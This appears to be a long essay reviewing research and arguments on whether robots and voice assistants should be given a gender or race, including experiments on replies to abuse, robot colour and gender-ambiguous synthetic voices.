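Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults from universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan (*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*). The reasoned reply again made the robot more credible than the control reply did, this time among both men and women. The *Bayes factor* was 7.9, meaning the data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differed in credibility as if they did not. They found no evidence that the effect varied between countries.

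The change in gender bias did not replicate, as none of the replies had more than a trivial effect on participants' beliefs about girls and computer science. The researchers suggest that young people may change their minds more easily than adults, but the boys' result is at least as likely to have been a fluke.

They also asked how the robot should have responded. The most popular choice in every country was to show empathy without apologising, but the countries did differ on whether the robot should apologise to the man who had abused it. No women in Sweden or the United States wanted it to, but about 24% of women and 29% of men in Japan did. The Japanese participants had watched Western-looking actors with subtitles, so they might have answered differently about a Japanese student. Still, giving every robot the same feminist script is a problem, because a reply that seems dignified in one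 country may seem rude in another.

Neither experiment included a male or androgynous robot, so they can't show whether Sara's gender made any difference. They also measured how people watching the abuse reacted, not whether the abuser would behave better next time. An exploratory study by Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2023) also looked at how onlookers react when someone physically abuses a robot.

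A robot's good example can even backfire. Winkle and colleagues cite a Japanese study by Maeda and colleagues in which people were less inclined to litter after watching a person clean up, but felt less guilty about littering after watching a robot do it.

### Years of use, and race

All of these experiments lasted a single session, whereas UNESCO's argument is about years of daily use. Winkle and colleagues say that showing a genuine change in attitudes would probably take long-term studies with repeated interactions. The nearest thing to long-term evidence here is a correlation found by Sim and colleagues, in which people who used image generators more often were more openly sexist. Exposure might have made them more sexist, but people with sexist views might also like image generators more.

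A company that makes voice assistants could test the claim fairly directly by randomly giving new customers a female, male or ambiguous default voice, then measuring some months later how they judged or treated women in an unrelated task. Some customers would change the voice, but the company could still compare the groups by the voice first assigned.

The same argument applies to race. If the robots that carry and clean are dark and the robots that teach are light, people might come to expect the same division among people. None of the experiments on robot colour described above tested this, because they measured reactions to robots or choices between them. Hitron and colleagues make the same point about most research on stereotypes and robots, including the shooter experiment. A direct test would have people work with robots of different colours and then measure how they treated people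 of different races, and the results might differ from those for gender.

### Is a demeaning robot wrong even if it changes nobody?

Some people would object to certain robots whatever the experiments showed, because they think it is wrong to represent a group in a demeaning way even if the robot has no harmful effect on how people think or behave.

Suppose a company built a servant robot as a racist caricature and sold it only to people already so racist that it couldn't make them worse. Most of us would still think the company had done something wrong. A natural explanation is that the robot expresses contempt for a group of people, and that they have grounds for complaint even if nobody treats them differently as a result.

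The same thought can apply to feminine assistants. *Technology becomes her* (Hester, 2017) discusses the critic Eva Gustavsson, who attributed the preference for feminine customer-service bots in the early 2000s to an assumption that women have a natural affinity for service work. If so, the design reflects a belittling idea even before anyone uses the product.

Computer scientists often speak of *representational harm*, but this term can blur the distinction between depictions that cause harm and depictions that are wrong in themselves. Sim and colleagues use it for unfair depictions that affect what people believe about a group, and through this its members' experiences and status. The claim that a depiction has these effects needs evidence, but the view that a demeaning depiction is wrong in itself does not.

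A sceptic can reply that a wrong needs a victim. If no woman is treated worse and no woman feels insulted, it is hard to say who has a complaint. It is also hard to say what a robot's design means, since one person may take a female voice at a hotel desk as a sign that women should serve, while another just finds it pleasant. And there is nothing shameful about being a receptionist, so saying that it demeans women to portray them as receptionists comes close to insulting receptionists.

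I find this reply convincing about some robots and not others.

A female voice can be interpreted in many ways, but one that thanks people for sexual insults is demeaning on almost any interpretation. The fault lies in the reply, which a company can change without changing the voice. Such replies also probably harm actual people. A woman who hears the exchange and feels humiliated is worse off, whether or not the man beside her then treats women differently. Researchers could measure this harm by asking women, which would be much easier than tracking behaviour for years.

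The amount of evidence needed also depends on the remedy. Rewriting an assistant's reply to abuse takes little effort, and in Winkle and colleagues' experiments the robot that argued back gained credibility, so even a modest chance of preventing harm is reason enough to do it. A ban on feminine robots would need much stronger evidence than anyone has produced that the way people treat these robots affects how they treat each other.

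Sim and colleagues note that representational harm can include leaving a group out. Concern about representation therefore doesn't automatically favour neutral robots. Someone who objects to robots that portray Black women as servants might also object if no robot looked like a Black woman.

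## Why might robots be given no gender and no race?

A robot with no gender or race can't depict any group as servants, which is one of the main arguments for neutral design. There are others, and the arguments about gender have developed largely separately from those about race.

### Winfield's arguments against gendered robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, helped to draft a set of ethical principles for British robotics. The fourth principle forbids designers to exploit vulnerable users through the illusion that a robot has emotions, and requires them to make it obvious that the robot is a machine. In a blog post, *Robots should not be gendered* (2016), Winfield used this principle to argue that a gendered robot is a deception. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

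1. A robot can't have a gender in any meaningful sense.
2. A designer who gives a robot gender cues makes people believe that it has a gender, or the characteristics they associate with one.
3. Designers should not deceive people who are vulnerable to the deception.
4. Everyone is vulnerable to gender cues, because everyone reacts to them.
5. So designers should not give robots gender cues.

Constructionists about gender will reject the first premise. In a comment on the post, a reader pointed out that Winfield himself calls gender a social construct, and asked why people couldn't then apply it to an object. Winfield replied that he had only speculated about robots one day inventing something like gender *for themselves*. This reply works only if having a gender requires some sense of oneself, which constructionists dispute.

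The second premise has a bigger problem, which is that people can react to gender cues without believing anything false. Winfield says that even an obviously mechanical robot will provoke a gendered response if it has a female body shape. But if people know they are looking at a machine, its designer has influenced them without deceiving them. Influence can also be wrong, for example if a company gives a robot a female voice because men will then hand over more money. But that is an objection to exploitation, and it applies to only some gendered robots.

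The argument could also rule out much more than gender. If it is deceptive to trigger a reaction that a machine doesn't merit, then a robot's smile is worse than its gender, since the smile suggests that the robot is happy. Sparrow said in a talk for the Carnegie Council that social robots work only to the extent that people attribute meaning to them. Banning every cue that prompts people to do this would end social robotics. Winfield doesn't seem to want that, since he praises the genderless voice of Nao, a robot with a name and a face.

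Winfield could judge a cue by whether it gives the user accurate information. Eyes that turn towards whatever the robot's cameras are tracking show people what it has noticed. A robot's gender doesn't indicate what it can do, so users lose no information if it is removed. Names are equally uninformative, but they mislead hardly anyone, and often the maker isn't responsible for them. Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, replied to Winfield in Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020). Two founders of robot companies told her they deliberately leave their robots unnamed, and know that a workplace has accepted one when the staff name it.

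The deception argument is most convincing when someone is actually misled, such as a confused patient who thinks a robot nurse is a woman who cares about them. But the harmful mistake is thinking the robot is a person, and an androgynous android could cause it too.

Winfield also argues that people expect a robot that looks human to behave like a human, so a robot "not much smarter than a washing machine" will disappoint them. He concludes that nobody should build androids until their intelligence matches their appearance. Keay describes supporting evidence from Savioke, the maker of a hotel delivery robot called Relay. In the company's early experiments, people expected a talking robot to answer questions and to be more competent than a beeping one, so Savioke gave Relay beeps instead of a voice.

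This is an argument against all humanlike robots, because people would expect just as much of a bald, grey, sexless android as of a feminine one. The argument also stops applying as robots improve, which Winfield accepts. He would be happy with androids of human-level intelligence, "provided they are androgynous", but that condition has to be justified by his other arguments.

It still holds in part. Robots can now converse fluently, so one that talks is less likely to disappoint people than it was in 2016. But robots still struggle with manual tasks. Robohub reported in October 2026 that no robot could yet reliably do a load of laundry from start to finish, and that even folding remained difficult. A robot that can explain how to do the laundry but can't reliably do it may disappoint its owner more than a silent one would.

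Winfield worries most about sexism. He thinks that a sexualised robot is more than an object because it represents women (or men), and that if people routinely treat such robots as objects, they will objectify real women more. The reader who had questioned his view of gender also objected that treating objects like people does not lead anyone to treat people like objects. Winfield replied by citing Kant's principle that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

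Kant's principle concerns what cruelty does to a person's character, and there is little direct evidence that behaviour towards robots carries over to people. Even if it does, the principle gives no special reason to remove gender, since kicking a genderless robot might harden someone just as much. Gender would matter only if men who abused feminine robots came to treat women in particular worse.

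Winfield's conclusion also covers robots that don't raise the worry about objectification. A male-voiced robot that checks in hotel guests, for example, doesn't objectify anybody. Some gendered robots might even reduce sexism. In the experiments by Sim and colleagues, pictures that reversed a stereotype weakened it, while an even mix of men and women made no significant difference. If robots work the same way, a female robot that teaches physics would do more to reduce sexism than a gender-neutral one.

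A more modest argument is that a robot's gender seems to do little for trust and may do some harm, so designers should leave it out unless they have a particular reason to include it. Perugia and Lisy drew a similar conclusion from the experiments. This argument avoids the objections above because it doesn't depend on whether robots can have a gender or whether users are deceived. But it fails when there is a good reason to give a robot a gender, and it assumes that designers are able to leave gender out.

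### Should a robot be male for its own good?

If robots ever had interests of their own, their makers might have a reason to make them male. Jackson and Williams discuss this possibility in *Social Good Versus Robot Well-Being*. They start from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's *principle of procreative beneficence*, which holds that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu accepted that this would mean choosing boys in a country with severe discrimination against women, even if the choice reinforced the discrimination.

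The philosopher John Danaher has suggested that the principle suits robots better than children. It would apply only to robots with *moral status*, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Some of the usual objections are weaker for such robots. For example, nobody has to be pregnant to make one, and makers can control a robot's development more precisely than parents can control a child's.

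Jackson and Williams reply that people judge robots differently according to their apparent gender, so in a sexist society the principle would require makers to give all such robots male cues. By the same reasoning, a racist society would get robots that looked White. They think this would be bad for everyone else. Women would see fewer robots that resembled them, and people would get even more used to thinking of male as the default. If the only feminine robots were those without moral status, people might also come to think that males matter more.

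Jackson and Williams allow for exceptions where the robot's interests and society's coincide. For example, a male digital assistant would probably receive less abuse than a female one, and would also weaken the stereotype of the female servant.

A neutral robot might avoid the conflict if people treated it as well as a male one. Jackson and Williams leave open whether designers can, or should, prevent people from gendering robots. One of their proposals is to give users the impression that a robot has moral status when its developers know it doesn't. This would spare the robot any harm, but Winfield wants designers to avoid this sort of illusion.

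### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow argues that designers who want to give a robot a race have no obviously acceptable choice. If robots are White, they exclude people of other races. If they are Black, Brown or Asian, they risk depicting people of those races as slaves, because robots exist to serve people and follow orders.

Sparrow counted the robots in ABOT, a database of robot pictures, by colour to show that most robots are white. He left out those that scored 24 or less out of 100 for human-likeness, which left 125 robots, and ignored grey or black joints unless they were very prominent.

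| Surface colour | Robots |
|---|---|
| Entirely white | 61 |
| Almost entirely white, with a splash of another colour | 21 |
| Mostly white, with a large area of another colour | 8 |
| Mostly silver | 16 |
| Mostly blue, red, green, yellow or another bright colour | 14 |
| Mostly grey | 2 |
| Mostly black or brown | 3 |

Sparrow concludes that people would probably see between 66% and 72% of the robots in the database as White, depending on whether the eight mostly white ones count. He thinks the share is higher among robots that people meet, because most of the robots in the database are research robots and the two humanoid social robots that had sold in significant numbers, Pepper and Nao, are both white.

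The count is good evidence of the color of robots' plastic, but it can't show what race people see in the robots. Five of the white robots have hair or facial features that make them look Asian. The count also leaves out humanoids launched since 2019, when Sparrow finished the paper.

Sparrow thinks that if people see white robots as White, this matters for the same reasons as a lack of diversity on television. People who never see themselves represented may find it harder to imagine themselves as equal citizens, especially in positions of authority. A row of White robots also suggests that the standard human body is White.

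Building robots in a wider range of colours, the obvious remedy, is risky because of the historical association between robots and slavery. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and is based on the Czech word *robota*, or forced labour. The robots in the play are organic beings that a company manufactures to work. They don't have dark skin, and Sparrow accepts that Čapek was probably thinking more about class than about the slave trade. The association with slavery became stronger when Americans took up the idea. Sparrow draws on the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, who found that debates about whether robots could be sentient closely resembled earlier debates about whether Africans had souls.

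In 1930 the American company Westinghouse made the association explicit when it built Rastus, a robot with black rubber skin, stereotyped features and the cotton overalls of a Black sharecropper. In its stage act, somebody shot an apple off its head. The scholar Simone Browne has argued that Rastus reassured White factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if machines took their jobs.

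Sparrow also uses Rastus as evidence about ordinary robots. He suggests that if a black surface could make Rastus Black, white surfaces may make Pepper and Nao White. He grants that this isn't proof, and it is fairly weak evidence, because audiences could also recognize Rastus as Black from its face, clothes, name and act. Pepper has no comparable cues that it is White.

The two sides of the dilemma are also in tension. If it is demeaning for a robot to represent a group, then the group loses little by being left out. If it isn't demeaning, then there is nothing wrong with making Black robots. Sparrow could answer that an obedient Black robot calls to mind the enslavement of Black people, while an obedient White robot evokes no comparable history.

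But the dilemma depends on the robot's job, and is most serious for butlers, cleaners and other robots whose whole job is to obey. A robot that teaches mathematics sets the homework, and one that advises patients tells them what to do, so either could look Black without looking much like a slave. Sparrow himself warns against a world in which the teaching robots are White and the shoeshine robots are Black, so he agrees that the job matters.

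### Why are intelligent machines white?

Companies told Ackerman that they make home robots white to match people's decor. If that is the reason, designers could easily choose another colour. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, think the reasons go deeper. They looked at humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images and films, and found that people nearly always portray artificial intelligence as white in colour, White in ethnicity, or both.

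The simplest explanation is that White designers think of a White person when they think of a person. In societies with a White majority, many people see Whiteness as the absence of race, so a White robot just looks like a robot to them. But White writers have often given other imaginary beings a different race. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, comes from another planet and is a caricature of an East Asian tyrant. Cave and Dihal infer that making intelligent machines White must be a choice. The simple explanation also fits badly with Sparrow's observation that, as far as he can tell, robotics laboratories in India build white robots too.

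Cave and Dihal offer two further explanations. One is that people associate Whiteness with intelligence, professional work and power, so they imagine a machine with these qualities as White. The other is that White people have long imagined utopias without people of colour. On this view, White robot servants would let their owners live in comfort without having to meet the people of colour who currently do the cleaning.

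These explanations are suggestive, but it is hard to see what would count against them, because a White robot supports one or the other whether it is a genius or a butler. Cave and Dihal call their method interpretive and say that their explanations need further investigation.

Their evidence from films also lacks a comparison. They list White actors who played robots, from Arnold Schwarzenegger in *The Terminator* to Alicia Vikander in *Ex Machina*. But White actors have played most leading roles in Hollywood films, so we would expect them to play most of the robots even if nobody associated intelligence with Whiteness. A better test would be whether robots are White more often than the human characters in the same films.

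There is some direct evidence that designers knowingly choose Whiteness, but it is anecdotal and concerns voice technology. Cave and Dihal repeat two stories from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In the first, a former Apple employee who had worked on Siri's speech recognition asked why the team wasn't including African American English, and his boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". In the second, a Black computer scientist gave his app a White voice so as not to "create friction".

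Cave and Dihal suggest three harms:

- White machines could strengthen the association between Whiteness and intelligence, and so affect who applies for jobs in technology and who gets them.
- People already tend to trust automated advice over human advice, and they might do so even more when the machine seems White and the human isn't.
- The public might worry too much about the jobs of White professionals, and too little about the groups that AI is likely to harm most.

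Changing the machines' colour could reduce the first two, if people then stopped seeing the machines as White. It would reduce the third much less, because that depends on whose jobs journalists and politicians choose to discuss.

Adding a few darker machines wouldn't necessarily help either. In a follow-up, *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal argue that portrayals of AI can be varied without being diverse, because White characters and machines get a wide range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. In *Ex Machina*, for example, the White android Ava is brilliant and outwits her maker, while Kyoko, an Asian-looking android, serves dinner and never speaks. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, adds that Whiteness itself takes several forms and interacts with gender. Ava and the Terminator, for instance, are both White but convey very different messages.

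### Robots that nobody can place

Sparrow thinks the only way out of the dilemma is to build robots that people struggle to assign a race to. He suggests making humanoids odd colours, such as blue or green, or giving up the humanoid shape.

Sparrow suspects that people may see silver and gold robots as White, even though silver seems an easy choice because it is the colour of metal and makes no reference to skin. He argues that Whiteness has always had less to do with skin colour, since White people's skin isn't white, than with supposed virtues such as purity and self-reliance. Gleaming machines in science fiction also suggest these virtues. People might also see a silver robot as White because any other race would seem stranger.

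The evidence is slightly more encouraging. In experiments by He and colleagues, silver and teal were popular for every job, and participants who chose silver were especially likely to say that it looked like metal or suited a machine. This suggests that silver makes people think of machinery. But He and colleagues treated silver and teal as non-racial and did not ask participants what race the robots seemed to have, so the experiments don't settle whether Sparrow is right.

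Bright colours have the advantage that no human group has blue or green skin. Sparrow's worry, the reverse of the one he has about silver, is that people associate robots with servants and so might see any humanoid that serves and isn't white as Black or Brown.

Painting a talking humanoid robot blue won't make it racially neutral, because people can also read race into its accent and mannerisms, as they have with aliens in films. Watto, a slave trader in the *Star Wars* films, is blue, has wings and looks nothing like a human being, but critics saw him as an antisemitic caricature because of his large nose, his accent and his obsession with money. Cave and Dihal mention him along with Jar Jar Binks, an alien whom critics saw as a caricature of a West Indian.

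Voice may be the hardest feature to make neutral, because a robot that speaks must have some accent. Cave and Dihal cite the critic Mark Marino, who argued that even ELIZA, a text chatbot from 1966, came across as White because it used standard middle-class English. Relay, a robot that delivers towels, avoids the problem by beeping, but that wouldn't work for most robot tutors and companions.

Animal and machine shapes are safer because people don't usually attribute race to animals, and are unlikely to attribute it to a robot seal like Paro or a box on wheels. But Sparrow acknowledges that giving up humanoids would be a serious loss to social robotics. Homes and workplaces have stairs, door handles and shelves that suit human bodies. A humanoid can also point, nod and look sad in ways people understand at once. Many roboticists believe these abilities make the humanoid shape the best for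 a social robot.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the two advantages come from different parts of the body. A robot needs legs to climb stairs and hands to open doors, but neither task requires a nose or skin. A designer could keep the useful limbs and replace the face with a light or a plain visor. A robot can also be expressive without looking human, as R2-D2 is in *Star Wars*. Robots that depend on subtle facial expressions, such as Ameca, would lose the most.

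However, a robot without a face may still seem to have a gender. People who rated the robots in ABOT associated legs and torsos with masculinity, so a faceless robot with strong limbs might have no race and still look male. Designers who want to avoid both gender and race may have to make a robot less humanlike than if they wanted to avoid only one.

### Objections to neutral robots

A common objection is that "neutral" robots end up male and white. Keay argues that Winfield notices only explicit gender cues, and that people also respond to an unmarked robot as "not female". A reader had already told Winfield in 2016 that people will think a robot is male if designers leave out feminine features. He replied that Nao and other robots have genderless voices. Testing that claim requires experiments with listeners.

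This objection holds for one kind of neutral design, in which the designer leaves out feminine cues, paints the robot white and doesn't test how people perceive it. A designer could instead show the robot to a test audience and, if they take it for male, add feminine cues until people are no more likely to call it "he" than "she". The finished robot would have gender cues, so it would strictly be gender-ambiguous rather than genderless, but it would avoid the masculine default. The equivalent for race is to stop assuming that a white robot has no race.

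A robot that seems androgynous in one country may seem male or female in another. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries meant its robot Wakamaru to be male, and gave it a conical body modelled on samurai armour and the hakama, a traditional Japanese garment. According to *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, almost all the students in a class at the University of Michigan thought it was female, because to them the cone looked like a petticoat. The manufacturer of the robot Pepper calls it gender-neutral, but Keay's impression is that Americans tend to see it as a female helper and people in Asia tend to see it as a boy. Her impression does not come from an experiment, but it suggests that makers would need to test a robot again in each country where they sell it.

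Other critics say that robots without a race don't represent anyone. If the trouble with white robots is that Black people never see robots like themselves, then blue robots don't help. Bartneck, who takes this view, thinks human-shaped robots should be as diverse as people, and told The Next Web (2019) that "it would be weird if all robots in Africa were white".

Supporters of neutral robots can reply that children are excluded only when others have something they lack. A Black child who sees only White robots misses out on seeing robots that look like them, as White children do, but no child has that if every robot is blue. A school can also represent the people it serves through its teachers, which surely matters more than what its robots look like.

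The reply is good, but it works fully only if nearly all robots are neutral. If one company makes its robot blue while most humanoids remain white, there is one fewer White robot but no additional Black one. Neutral robots also can't contradict a stereotype the way a Black robot doctor or a female robot engineer might. In *Degrees of Freedom*, Williams (2025) argues that roboticists tend to reinforce white patriarchal power and could subvert it instead. Someone who wants robots to subvert that power may find neutrality too timid.

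Finally, it may be impossible to stop people from seeing gender and race in robots. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is mostly white, with a black head and large black panels. After Tesla presented the concept in 2021, the digital ethics expert Davi Ottenheimer argued that it evoked blackface and the fantasy of a Black servant under complete control. Sparrow told Scientific American that he thinks he sees Optimus as White, and suspects Tesla added the black parts to make the design easier to defend. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia thinks people who look for race in robots start to misperceive their colours. Experts disagree so much about this one robot that its maker has little control over what the public will see.

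But a design can be worthwhile without working on everyone. Few people said that race did not apply to the skin-toned robots that Bartneck and colleagues showed them. If 80% said this of a green robot, its design would avoid most of the problem. None of the experiments on robot colour described above included this question about green or blue robots, though testing this would be one of the cheapest experiments in the field.

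Responsibility also depends on what the maker tried to do. Westinghouse wanted audiences to see Rastus as Black and to laugh. If a company paints its robot green to avoid giving it a race, tests it with a range of people and fixes what it can, it has treated those people with respect, even if some of them still see the robot as having a race.

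## Can a voice or face be gender-neutral, and do people accept it?

Winfield told his critics that Nao and other robots already have genderless voices. Whether a voice is genderless depends on what listeners hear. Several teams have made voices meant to sound neither male nor female and tested them on people. The best known is Q, which Copenhagen Pride and four partners created hoping to end gender bias in voice assistants. Apple has added a gender-ambiguous voice to Siri's English version.

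### How to make an ambiguous voice

The simplest way to make a voice gender-neutral is to choose a pitch between those of typical men and women. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) gives typical ranges of 85–180 Hz for men and 140–255 Hz for women. Q's designers placed its pitch where these ranges overlap, between 140 and 180 Hz. Mooshammer and Etzrodt report that studies of human voices suggest a narrower ambiguous range of about 145–165 Hz.

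A designer can use audio software to move an existing voice into the gender-neutral pitch range. Tolmeijer and colleagues lowered one of Google's synthetic voices by three semitones, which would take a 200 Hz voice to about 168 Hz. But changing the pitch alone may not be enough. Bryant and colleagues adjusted the pitch of a voice for the robot Pepper but not its formants. Of 50 participants, 64% heard the result as male and 30% as neither male nor female.

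Mooshammer and Etzrodt varied both the pitch and the formants of a single Google voice, so that differences between two speakers' habits couldn't affect the result. They made many versions, tested how male or female each one sounded, and picked their final voices from these. Women's formants are about 1.15 to 1.2 times as high as men's, so raising a man's formants by roughly 7 to 10% puts them halfway between the two.

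Other designers start with people who don't sound typically male or female. Danielescu and colleagues took advice from nonbinary and transgender people and blended masculine and feminine features of speech into a synthetic voice called Sam. Székely and Hope trained a speech synthesiser on recordings of speakers who don't fit the usual categories. They produced a range of voices, since such speakers vary as much as anyone else, and asked nonbinary people who rely on speech-generating devices to evaluate them.

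These methods produce very different voices. De Cet requested recordings for all 36 papers in the review of ambiguous voices and obtained four voices, which varied widely in pitch, resonance and voice quality. De Cet later ran experiments with six voices that their makers or earlier researchers had described as ambiguous. Their pitch ranged from 124 Hz, about that of a typical man, to 249 Hz, well above that of a typical woman.

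### A voice can be average without sounding ambiguous

A voice that listeners rate, on average, halfway between male and female may still sound gendered to nearly all of them. Half could be certain that it is a man and half that it is a woman, which would give the same average as if they were all unsure.

Q seems to be somewhere between the two. Its producers reported that about half of testers called it ambiguous, and that the rest split evenly between male and female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt mention 4,500 participants, while Reina and colleagues mention 4,600 and describe them all as nonbinary. If they were all nonbinary, the test provides little evidence of how most people hear Q.

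In their own experiment, Mooshammer and Etzrodt had 343 German speakers try a new voice assistant called Kim, a name Germans give to both boys and girls. Kim had a male, female or ambiguous voice and told each participant a fact about aeroplanes, penguins or love. Participants then rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female).

The 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice gave it an average rating of 2.82, close to the midpoint. But only 20% chose the midpoint, while 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female. Even the 20% is hard to interpret, because the midpoint meant "neither/I cannot judge", which covers both people who heard no gender and people who couldn't decide which gender they heard.

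The ambiguous voice made people less certain about gender. About 90% of those who heard the male or female voice chose the extreme end of the scale, compared with a quarter of those who heard the ambiguous one. Making listeners less certain is probably a more realistic aim than getting everyone to hear no gender.

The ambiguous voice also slightly changed which traits people attributed to the assistant. On warm, communal traits, it scored 2.28 out of 5, between the male voice (2.05) and the female voice (2.47) but not significantly different from either. On agentic traits such as assertiveness, it scored lower than both, at 2.97 compared with 3.21 and 3.25, and the difference from the female voice was significant (p = .04). Making a voice ambiguous may therefore weaken the stereotype about warmth and make the speaker seem a little less capable of getting things done.

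Something similar happens with race. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite Holliday's finding that listeners split almost equally over whether two of Siri's newer voices sounded Black or White. Most individual listeners may have heard one race or the other, even though a company could call those voices racially ambiguous.

### Does an ambiguous voice make a robot less gendered?

A robot's body and job may also affect how people gender it, perhaps more than its voice does. In a video study with 111 participants, Torre and colleagues (2023) used robots whose bodies and occupations fitted masculine or feminine stereotypes, and compared them with and without an ambiguous voice. De Cet reports that participants gendered the robots less when they had the ambiguous voice, and did not find them more uncanny or less trustworthy.

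This is encouraging for designers who can't change a robot's body, since they can still change its voice in software. However, the effect might not be specific to ambiguous voices. A clearly male voice might also make people see a feminine robot as less feminine, simply because the cues conflict.

De Cet and colleagues (2025) compared an ambiguous voice with male and female ones by asking people to draw the robot they imagined. Each of the 180 participants heard one short recording of a robot in a job that people associate with men (security guard), with women (secretary) or with neither (tour guide), then had 10 to 15 minutes to draw it. The researchers coded the drawings for hair, clothing, facial features and body shape, and asked participants whether they had a gender in mind.

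People who heard the feminine or masculine voice drew only robots that matched the voice's gender. Those who heard the ambiguous voice mostly drew robots that looked neutral or mixed masculine and feminine features. One drew a feminine-looking secretary with a beard, a strong jaw and a suit. But when the ambiguous voice belonged to a tour guide, the job with no strong stereotype, several people drew or described a male robot.

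Some of the difference between the results for the male and female voices could come from the jobs. The study had only five combinations of voice and job, so it did not pair every voice with every job.

In a follow-up (2026), De Cet and colleagues had each participant listen to a robot tour guide introduce itself and build a body for it from a kit of heads, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet. The researchers had modelled the parts on the earlier drawings. Each part was masculine, feminine or neutral, and humanlike, machine-like or in between.

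People who heard the masculine or feminine voice used more parts of that gender, while those who heard the ambiguous voice used fewer gendered parts of either kind. But people who heard the ambiguous voice chose masculine torsos more often than those who heard the feminine voice did, and even robots that their builders called neutral had some gender cues. De Cet takes this as a sign that people give up feminine cues more easily than masculine ones. The torso result also fits the finding from *The Shape of Our Bias* that people associate torsos with masculinity.

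Ambiguous voices might reduce gendering because they sound artificial, rather than because their gender is hard to place. In the building study, the ambiguous voice led people to use fewer humanlike parts and more machine-like or hybrid ones, while the masculine voice did the opposite. Less humanlike robots tend to look less gendered.

The voice used in the drawing study makes this more plausible. De Cet chose that voice, Sam, because listeners found it the most balanced of the six voices, but in a separate experiment listeners also rated it the least humanlike. A fair test would compare an ambiguous voice with male and female voices that sound equally artificial. If the difference in gendering disappeared, a designer could get the same benefit from any voice that sounded like a machine.

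### Ambiguous, not genderless

Q's makers called it genderless. When asked about its gender, Siri sometimes answers, "I am genderless. Like cacti. And certain species of fish." In a 2020 essay, *Gender ambiguous, not genderless*, Sutton argues that "genderless" is the wrong description of a talking machine.

Sutton argues that people tend to give a gender to anything with humanlike features, and that sound is only one source of gender cues. A voice assistant also comes in an object with a shape and colour, has a name and a brand, and talks about particular topics. A designer who removes the gender cues from the sound leaves these others in place, and they may matter more once the sound no longer indicates a gender.

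There is good evidence that context can influence how people categorize an ambiguous face. Mooshammer and Etzrodt describe an experiment by Freeman and colleagues in which people were more likely to see a mixed Asian and White face as Asian in front of a typical Chinese scene and as White in front of an American one.

The evidence for voices is weaker. Sutton predicted that an ambiguous voice would take on the gender of its topic. In Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment, the voice's perceived gender did not differ significantly whether it talked about aeroplanes, penguins or love (p = .361). People who considered their topic more feminine did hear a more feminine voice (p = .008), which the researchers interpret as support for Sutton. But participants rated the topic after hearing the voice, so a voice that sounded feminine may have made the topic seem more feminine. Comparing the randomly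 assigned topics is a better test of cause and effect, though with 113 people divided among three topics, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Words can also carry gender. Japanese has several words for "I", and speakers choose between them partly by gender. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Fujii and colleagues in which listeners heard ChatGPT voices use different ones. Hearing a feminine voice use *boku*, which usually indicates a male speaker, or a masculine voice use the feminine *atashi* disrupted listeners' idea of who was speaking. Designers of Japanese-speaking robots therefore have to consider gender when choosing the robot's word for "I" as well as its voice.

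The experiments on ambiguous voices support Sutton's description. Four-fifths of the people who heard Kim's ambiguous voice leaned towards one gender, and half of those who heard Q assigned it a gender. "Ambiguous" is more accurate than "genderless" for these voices, because listeners disagreed or hesitated about the gender but many still heard one.

A company that thinks its voice is ambiguous, rather than genderless, has a reason to check which listeners find it ambiguous and which hear a man or a woman. Older listeners in the German study heard the voice as slightly more feminine than younger listeners did (p = .048), so a voice that seems balanced to students may not seem balanced to care home residents. That result is only just significant, but testing a voice on its intended users costs little.

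Sutton's claim goes too far if it means that everyone always gives a talking machine a gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study by Fortunati and colleagues in which 20% of participants called Alexa neutral or something other than male or female, despite its feminine name and default voice. About half the participants used no gendered language when talking about Alexa. Some people seem to think of a voice assistant as a genderless machine, but designers can't rely on most people doing so.

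### Do people like ambiguous voices less?

The strongest evidence that ambiguous voices have a drawback comes from advertising. In *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, Shahryar Mohsenin and Kurt Munz report five studies with 3,684 adults. People rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. The researchers preregistered all five studies, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they had less freedom to pick out favourable results.

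Mohsenin and Munz call the problem *social disfluency*, the unease listeners feel when they can't tell a speaker's gender. That unease then affects what they think of the product, even though the narrator's voice has no bearing on the quality of, for example, a toothpaste.

In an experiment reported in an early poster about this work (Mohsenin, 2021), participants heard descriptions of two similar toothpastes, one in a clearly female voice and the other in the same kind of voice with its pitch lowered to make its gender ambiguous. Participants rated the first toothpaste they heard about 5.10 out of 7 on average if the voice was ambiguous and 5.42 if it was female. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and just missed statistical significance (p = .064).

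People also found it harder to tell the gender of the lowered voice, and this difficulty statistically accounted for the drop in liking. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the same people gave both ratings. Anyone who disliked the edited voice for another reason might have given it lower ratings for both.

In the five published studies, unfamiliarity was the best explanation for the negative reactions. A voice becomes familiar as people hear it more, and Mohsenin and Munz conclude that this exposure can overcome their initial dislike.

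With repeated exposure, though, people may like a voice less before they like it more. In *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices*, 238 university students rated voices they had heard different numbers of times. They liked voices more after hearing them eight times, but they preferred new voices to those they had heard two or five times. These were not ambiguous voices, and the pattern needs replication. If it holds for robots, someone who lives with a robot would get past this dip on the first day, while visitors to a shop or museum might leave during it.

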